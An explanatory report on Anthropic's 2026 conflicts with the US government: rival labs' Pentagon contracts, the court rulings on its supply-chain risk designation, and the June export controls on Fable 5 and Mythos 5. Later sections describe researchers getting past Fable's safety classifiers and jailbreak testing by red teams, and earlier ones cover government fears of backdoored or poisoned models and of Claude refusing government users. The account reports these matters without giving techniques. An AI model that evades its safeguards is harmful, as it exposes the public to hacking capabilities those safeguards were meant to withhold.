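Musk's xAI reached a deal for classified work before OpenAI did. It had agreed to terms by 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Google followed in the last week of April, and its reported terms are looser than OpenAI's.

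Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. On the two disputed uses, the contract says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to the news site The Information, as quoted by PYMNTS. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the sentence could be read to permit mass surveillance if a human oversees it. Under the contract, Google also has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

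Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

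On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives only one condition on how the AI can be used, which is that it be for "lawful operational use".

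The list makes Anthropic look more isolated than it was. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle mainly supply computing, and Reflection had not publicly released a model by July. Of the five companies usually counted as frontier labs, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX are on the list. Meta is also missing, though that does not mean it refused the terms.

Warren asked Hegseth on 6 July for the full text of all eight agreements. She wanted to know whether they were identical, and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language than it had offered Anthropic. The papers released in September did not answer these questions, because the government had not yet produced any company's classified-network contracts except OpenAI's. The table compares the terms known so far with those Anthropic sought.

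| | Anthropic (sought) | OpenAI | Google (reported) | SpaceX and the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance | Not public |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | None where law or policy requires human control | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
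| Who interprets the limits | Disputed; Michael believed Anthropic would | Not public; OpenAI says it could terminate after a breach | Google has no veto over lawful decisions | Not public |
| Binding beyond existing law | Yes | Probably on purchased data; barely on weapons | Probably not | Not public |
| What the supplier can check | Almost nothing after delivery | Uses its own classifiers and staff, it says; details redacted | Not public; must adjust filters on request | Not public |

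### How large was the difference?

Anthropic wanted a contractual ban on autonomous weapons that would hold even if Pentagon policy changed, while OpenAI accepted one that depends on that policy. The contractual difference was large, but the practical difference in 2026 was probably smaller, because OpenAI's cloud-only terms rule out putting its models inside a drone and Anthropic had shown some willingness to make exceptions for missile defence.

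OpenAI's terms on surveillance were at first far from Anthropic's position but ended up fairly close to it. A court might read the amended clause narrowly, and Anthropic's broader wording would have left less room for dispute. However, Anthropic would have had little chance of discovering a violation. If OpenAI's monitoring works as described, its weaker promise could protect Americans better than Anthropic's would have. Whether it does is quite uncertain, because much of the contract remains secret.

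Google's position was further from Anthropic's than OpenAI's was. Google stated the same two concerns but, under the reported terms, gave up both control over its own filters and the power to object. It isn't publicly known whether xAI and the other companies asked for any limits.

The earlier contracts also make it harder to argue that Anthropic was the only company with principles. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all accepted language about refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this cast doubt on the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. Her criticism goes a little too far, because "autonomous systems" need not mean weapons that choose their own targets. But Anthropic had willingly joined a military partnership and was arguing about its limits.

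### The employees' letters

Many employees at Google and OpenAI wanted their companies to take the same position as Anthropic. More than 100 Google AI workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same red lines. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. In a separate open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", staff of both companies urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands. Early signatories included about 175 people from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*.

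Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) covered the letter on 27 February, the day OpenAI announced its agreement. The letter eventually drew nearly 900 signatures (Fortune, 2026), and some employees also supported Anthropic in court. The protest did not stop OpenAI's deal, but it was part of the backlash that led Altman to renegotiate, so it may have helped produce the clause on purchased data.

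Google employees tried again in April, this time asking for more than Anthropic had. CBS News' *Hundreds of Google workers urge CEO to refuse classified AI work* quoted their request that chief executive Sundar Pichai "refuse to make our AI systems available for classified workloads". Anthropic had been doing classified work for years and wanted to continue. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) put the number of signatories at more than 600, a small fraction of Google's workforce.

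Google signed its agreement within days. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to. Fortune (2026) observed that Google could now defend the deal by pointing to rivals with similar terms and to the legal and business risks of refusing, which the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had shown. The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had begun over the GenAI.mil platform. On 31 August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the platform, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

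## Was the government entitled to blacklist Anthropic?

Two courts have given different answers. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had punished Anthropic illegally. Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had lawfully shut Claude out of its supply chain. Neither court was reviewing the other's decision. Both accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, but they disagreed about whether it could also declare Anthropic a security risk, a step that binds its contractors too.

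### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's determination of 3 March relied on two statutes. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, arose from concern in Congress in 2010 that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 describe the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The newer, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to the heads of other agencies. The two statutes define supply-chain risk in similar terms, with some important differences.

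| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
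| Required findings, in writing | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Other steps | Consult procurement officials; explain the decision to Congress, including the alternatives considered | Notify the supplier and let it respond, though an urgent security need can delay this |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

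Under the 2018 Act, a supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may hear the challenge (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two suits on 9 March. The San Francisco suit also challenged two actions that did not depend on § 4713: Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Claude, and Hegseth's post forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

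### The case in San Francisco

Lin blocked all three actions with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reported that she rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" behind the designation. Her order still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, but did not ask for emergency relief. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

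The judge's August decision was a summary judgment, a final ruling that a court can give without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. The longest part of her decision dealt with Anthropic's retaliation claim. To win on that claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

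The government's lawyers argued that bargaining over a contract is not protected speech, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin answered that negotiations can raise matters of great public concern, and that limits on government use of AI are one. She found the motive in what officials had said and written. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology, and Michael had complained in a memorandum about its conduct in the press. She also relied on timing, because Anthropic had kept its restrictions for two years and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

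Hegseth's ultimatum weakens the claim that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's criticism. On 24 February he offered to spare the company if it signed, which suggests that the refusal mattered more to him than the criticism. Lin replied that the government's lawyers now feared Anthropic would secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, so a signature could not have removed the risk they described. That reply exposes a contradiction in the government's case, but it does not show what Hegseth would have done if Amodei had signed. He would probably have dropped the matter. If he was willing to do that, though, he can hardly have believed that Anthropic would sabotage its models, which strengthens the company's argument that the statute did not cover it.

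The government also has more freedom to respond to what its employees and contractors say than to what the public says. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies went far beyond ending a contract. Even if it did apply, she wrote, the measures were much broader than the risk required. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

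On due process, Lin found that the designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The government therefore owed the company notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless there was an emergency. She found no emergency, and no secrecy to protect, since the government had filed its whole record publicly. With notice, Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company could access a deployed model. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have notified the company Hesai before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

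Lin read § 3252 as concerning hidden attacks by an adversary, and Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. Michael had written that restrictive terms amounted to an "operational veto" and so met the legal definition. Lin thought this view could make any stubborn supplier an adversary of the United States.

The government's concessions about backdoors made her task easier. Its lawyers had dropped Michael's main warning, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a battle, and relied instead on the danger that a future version could be poisoned. They did not claim that the Pentagon's audit of the Anthropic technology already in its systems had found tampering. According to Fortune (2026), they argued on 30 July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon struggles to evaluate them. That is a serious point about AI in general, but it applies equally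 to the OpenAI and Google models that the Pentagon was bringing onto its classified networks that summer.

Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary and procedurally defective. Hegseth had declared in writing that no less intrusive measure would do, but the record contained no discussion of any alternative. The six identical letters he sent to congressional committees also lacked the discussion the law requires. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government called these errors harmless. Lin thought following the proper steps might have changed the decision, and she saw Michael's hasty memorandum and the government's shifting explanations as signs of pretext.

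Anthropic did not win every claim. Lin rejected its argument that Trump's order exceeded any power a president has under the Constitution or an act of Congress, because Anthropic had only cited a few procurement statutes in passing. She also ruled against it on all claims involving agencies that had taken no relevant action, such as the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve's board. Anthropic lost one statutory claim against five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose steps to cut off Claude were only provisional. These losses made little difference, because Lin still held that those five had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. Gellis and Masnick report in *Supply chain risk stories* that she gave Anthropic the relief it wanted: a permanent injunction and an order setting aside Hegseth's action.

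### The Washington case

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive from the start. On 11 March, Anthropic asked it to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued, pointing out that the Pentagon was forbidding contractors to use Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. The court refused on 8 April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. However, it agreed to hear the case quickly.

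Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, presented the refusal as a victory. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* objected that the judges had not endorsed the designation, which was true at the time. But the argument on 19 May suggested that two of them were leaning toward the government. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Gregory Katsas set aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the supposed kill switch, and asked whether an unpredictable model was enough of a risk by itself. Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Trump had appointed both. Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

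By 4 June Anthropic had received the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration, which kept the company excluded. The court then joined a new petition, No. 26-1162, to the original case, No. 26-1049, and asked for more briefs. It rejected both petitions on 25 September.

#### Katsas's opinion

Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, began by describing how Anthropic limits Claude. The company trains the model to follow a written constitution of values and has disabled some tasks outright, such as helping to make biological weapons. Katsas wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. He added that a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed. In his view, this gave the Pentagon "ample support" for finding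 a national security risk.

Katsas found no requirement of a bad motive in § 4713, although Anthropic had argued that it is aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. He relied on the dictionary meanings of its verbs. To "manipulate" a product can mean simply to control it skilfully, and to "deny" its use can mean to decline to allow it. On his reading, a supplier that builds in limits and insists on them does both. He said the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

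The wording of § 4713 gives Katsas real support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, so the others may not require malice. The statute also refers to "any person", while the older § 3252 refers to "an adversary". A court could accept everything Lin wrote about § 3252 and still think § 4713 is broader.

Katsas's account of the facts is less well supported, because the main refusal on record involved the commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had not objected to the overseas use. Katsas was right that training can affect Claude's behavior in ways that are hard to predict, but the same is true of every other lab's models. This risk is a reason for the Pentagon to test Claude carefully, and perhaps to prefer a more compliant model, but it is a weaker reason to expel one supplier and keep the others.

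Katsas also rejected both constitutional claims. On due process, he held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest it. The 2018 Act expressly allows notice after an exclusion when the need is urgent. On free speech, he held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. Lin had focused instead on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the talks. The ultimatum fits Katsas's account of the Pentagon's motive better than Lin's, but Michael's complaints about the press fit Lin's.

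The majority gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved national security. It wrote that the president and the secretary of war must determine "how best to balance the competing risks", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

#### Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed about the statute, and her dissent addresses only that question. She applied the same rules of interpretation as the majority, together with the history of the law, and concluded that Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who used deception to carry out "intentionally subversive" acts. Anthropic had no hidden purpose and had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not permit.

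The text supports her as well. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read a general phrase in that position as covering more of the same kind of thing. A dictionary can show that people sometimes use "manipulate" innocently, but not which sense Congress intended beside "sabotage". Frazier (2026) made a similar criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, contrasting the majority's use of the dictionary with what Congress had written about the threats it wanted to address.

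Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, a supplier willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating the product. Nearly all commercial software has a licence that limits its use, so the majority's definition would let the Pentagon treat an ordinary licence dispute as a threat to national security, even if the supplier had been honest about its terms.

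The majority's best answer is that even when the definition is met, the Pentagon must still find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. At oral argument, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, named an obvious alternative: the Pentagon could stop doing business with the company. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. Elsewhere the government made the better point that refusing to buy from Anthropic directly would not stop a subcontractor from building Claude into a military system. Yet the Pentagon could forbid that in its contracts without calling anyone a security risk. If courts do not examine such alternatives closely, the requirement will not restrain the Pentagon much. Henderson's reading is therefore more convincing, though the difference between "an adversary" and "any person" makes the question closer than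 it was in the San Francisco case.

### Anthropic's supporters in court

The lawsuits suggest that Anthropic was less isolated than it appeared. Outsiders can file friend-of-the-court briefs to inform the judges, and the opinion in the Washington case lists fifteen supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government.

Groups with different concerns backed Anthropic. A group of 149 former judges argued that national security creates no exception to ordinary judicial review, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that wrote their brief. The libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined other free-speech groups in supporting the company. Former military leaders and national security officials, Catholic theologians, and the American Federation of Teachers also supported it.

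Industry groups were more concerned about their own members. In San Francisco, trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" and companies unsure what to do about products they had already made with Claude's help. They feared that the government might treat their members the same way, without any findings or process. In the same court, 38 people working in AI argued that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington in a personal capacity. OpenAI itself opposed the designation, but neither it nor any other rival frontier lab filed a brief there in its own name.

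The government's sole supporter in Washington was Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". He also accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a moderate form of the Pentagon's strongest argument. It is a good reason to replace Anthropic, which Lin never prevented the Pentagon from doing.

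On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported the request, along with former security officials and the theologians. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthened America's lead in AI and conformed with Catholic teaching, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The request was still pending on 20 November, and the September ruling stands until the full court acts. Morse predicted that the court would grant the request, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive, but three cases are a small sample.

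### How both rulings can stand

The Pentagon can obey both courts at once because they ruled on different actions. Lin set aside the § 3252 designation, Hegseth's wider boycott and the agencies' compliance with Trump's order. She had no power over the § 4713 designation, because Congress reserved review of it for the D.C. Circuit. That court left the designation in force, but it was not hearing an appeal of her ruling, as the law firm Jones Walker had pointed out in the spring.

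The rulings are compatible in principle on the statutes, because the definitions differ. They are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution, because the courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from largely the same events. Lin was judging a set of government actions that included two angry social media posts and a ban covering agencies with no role in defence, while the D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower exclusion. That probably explains only some of the disagreement. If the government pursues an appeal in the California case, the Ninth Circuit may find Katsas's reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it.

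For users of Claude, the result is close to the position that MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, described in April:

- **A defence contractor** may not use Claude in its work for the Pentagon, but may use it elsewhere. An aerospace company could use Claude to help design an airliner and would have to keep it out of a military aircraft programme. The line is harder to draw for shared tools, such as a library of code that serves both.
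- **A civilian agency** may buy and use Claude. Lin's order stops the agencies she ruled against from carrying out Trump's ban, though none has to choose Anthropic. Under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of § 4713, another agency head could try to issue a separate exclusion, but would have to make the required findings and would risk a new claim of retaliation.
- **An ordinary company** with no Pentagon work faces no restriction from either designation. It may also sell to or invest in Anthropic. Even military contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic, because Hegseth's wider ban had no legal basis.

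### Removing Claude from military systems

Several agencies had acted within hours of Trump's post. The State Department told staff to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. The March injunction halted the wider campaign, and by April the administration was reportedly complying with it. Some agencies were soon discussing or using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

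Anthropic's removal from the Pentagon was more lasting. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to take the company's products off all systems and networks within 180 days, by the start of September. After Lin's August ruling the Pentagon continued to classify Anthropic as a supply-chain risk for the defence industry, according to OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026). The § 4713 designation, which her ruling did not affect, gave the Pentagon a legal basis for this.

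In September the Pentagon said that about 90% of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic. If that is accurate, the department took about six months to replace most of its classified use of Claude, which had been the only frontier model on those systems, though it did not quite finish by the original deadline. That speed weakens the claim that the military could not do without Claude and supports Lin's view that the Pentagon could have protected itself by changing suppliers. If Anthropic wins before the full D.C. Circuit, it could regain the right to compete for military work, but the Pentagon would not have to bring Claude back.

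## Why did Washington restrict Anthropic's best models in June?

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, away from foreign nationals, and the company switched both off for everyone. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had just told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. When Amodei did not commit to doing so, they turned to export controls. Until then, Anthropic had gotten along much better with the civilian side of the government than with the Pentagon.

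### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was a general-purpose model whose skill at programming also made it very good at hacking. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers had missed, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

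Such a model can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it. Anthropic therefore restricted access to Mythos and gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by 2 June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

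Anthropic discussed Mythos with US officials from the start, and Amodei visited the White House in April. Over the spring the company worked with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and several national security agencies on what became President Trump's 2 June executive order on advanced AI. Some agencies were discussing or using Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude, so evidently not all of the government shared the Pentagon's view that Anthropic was a security risk.

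### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it decided that its safeguards were strong enough. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that flag requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at the launch that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and that some of the requests they caught were harmless.

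This design made the classifiers the main barrier between the public and the most capable hacking model in the world. In Anthropic's tests, outside researchers competing for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test, and Anthropic warned that probably nobody could rule one out. It hoped to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch the people using them, and it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help.

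A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and heard no objection. Another person close to the company told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable and had approved it. Officials have described the launch differently. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the new executive order. That order invited developers to show advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) pointed out that the order also explicitly barred mandatory licensing.

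### The order of 12 June

Amazon contacted the administration on the evening of Thursday 11 June. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. It is odd that Amazon would do this much damage to a company it partly owns. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cited an unnamed source who claimed the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which may explain it. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

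White House officials asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to look at the findings. The agency told them Fable's guardrails could be stripped away, and the officials felt they now had "proof", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

The two sides describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had started early that day and spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official claimed that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to the company denied there was any retreat and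 said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Amodei did speak to officials that day. He asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw Fable, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, later wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem, which people close to Anthropic deny. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because officials who wanted the model offline that afternoon could easily have taken a request for more time as a refusal.

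Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. He relied on a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. Reuters's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an export control expert who said the department had never used this power before. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

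### Why Americans lost access too

If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, US export rules can treat this as an export, known as a deemed export. Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would have had to know the nationality of every user, including its own employees, and it had no reliable way to check this in real time.

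Many requests also reach Claude indirectly. For example, a company may build the model into a sales platform or coding tool used by staff in several countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that these hidden connections could also break the rules.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. That is true, since Lutnick's letter did not tell the company to cut off Americans. But the order took effect immediately, and switching everything off was the only safe way to obey it that evening. With a few months' warning, Anthropic could probably have checked nationality for at least its large business customers.

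The order's legality is less certain. Export control specialists told Reuters that using an AI model over the internet does not normally count as an export, because the model stays on its developer's servers and the regulations do not control remote access. Anthropic complied, so the question remained unsettled.

The shutdown alarmed American allies. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

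### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic first responded, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique had revealed a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. The company called the finding narrow and argued that recalling a model over it would set a standard no frontier developer could meet.

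Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is a little less dismissive, acknowledging that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but several of the models are public, so others could repeat the test.

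Many security professionals agreed with the company. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls. About 100 people had signed it by the next day, including some from Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The signatories described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". In their view, the government had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). They also recommended that the government enforce its rules openly, give companies time to fix problems and do no more than public safety requires, Nextgov/FCW (2026) reported.

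Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders ask of AI every day, and that the government's response was far out of proportion. She and many of the signatories work in cyber defence, so they were hardly neutral about losing a useful tool, but they were also unusually well placed to judge Amazon's findings.

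Fox Business gave a much more alarming account, saying that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Stamos's account contradicts this. He told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully automatic attacks, and that Amazon had not claimed to have made Fable search something as large as the Linux kernel for every flaw.

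The administration had a better argument that did not depend on the particular flaws in Amazon's report. Fable had Mythos's abilities underneath its classifiers, while GPT-5.5 did not. If Amazon's researchers could get past the classifiers within three days of launch, a hostile government might eventually get much further. An official told Axios that this was why other companies' models did not worry the administration in the same way. Comparing Fable's answers with those of weaker models does not remove that concern.

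The concern is reasonable, but it was equally reasonable on 9 June. Anthropic had said publicly that some jailbreaks would succeed, and the government had still let the launch go ahead. Amazon's report added fairly little, since the technique reached only tasks that Anthropic blocks as a precaution because they are close to dangerous ones. On the public evidence, officials had better grounds for demanding a quick investigation than for issuing an emergency order, which was poorly justified. The NSA may have seen something more serious that remains secret, which would change this judgment.

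Officials were the order's main public defenders. An unnamed technology policy expert in Washington told Fox Business that the administration would naturally be tough on a company that leads the conversation about AI safety and then appears reluctant to deal with a safety problem. Sacks made the same complaint, writing that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer model on sale over safety. Anthropic had spent two months warning publicly how dangerous Mythos could be, so it should have expected officials to take a reported bypass seriously. Those warnings help explain the officials' impatience, but they are weaker evidence that Fable was dangerous.

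### Was the order political?

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection and said the administration valued the company's technical abilities. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy under Trump, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

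Some evidence does point to politics. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had made things worse by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". The source said it also did not help that Chris Krebs had vouched for her analysis. Trump had fired Krebs as head of the government's cybersecurity agency for contradicting his claims about the 2020 election. If the source is right, officials judged a technical opinion partly by the politics of the people who gave or endorsed it.

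The procedure was also weak. The administration used a power for the first time, days after ruling out mandatory licensing, and its letter gave Anthropic no technical details. On 18 June, two House members from each party asked the Commerce Department to explain its legal authority and technical evaluation, Rep. Sam Liccardo's office announced. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

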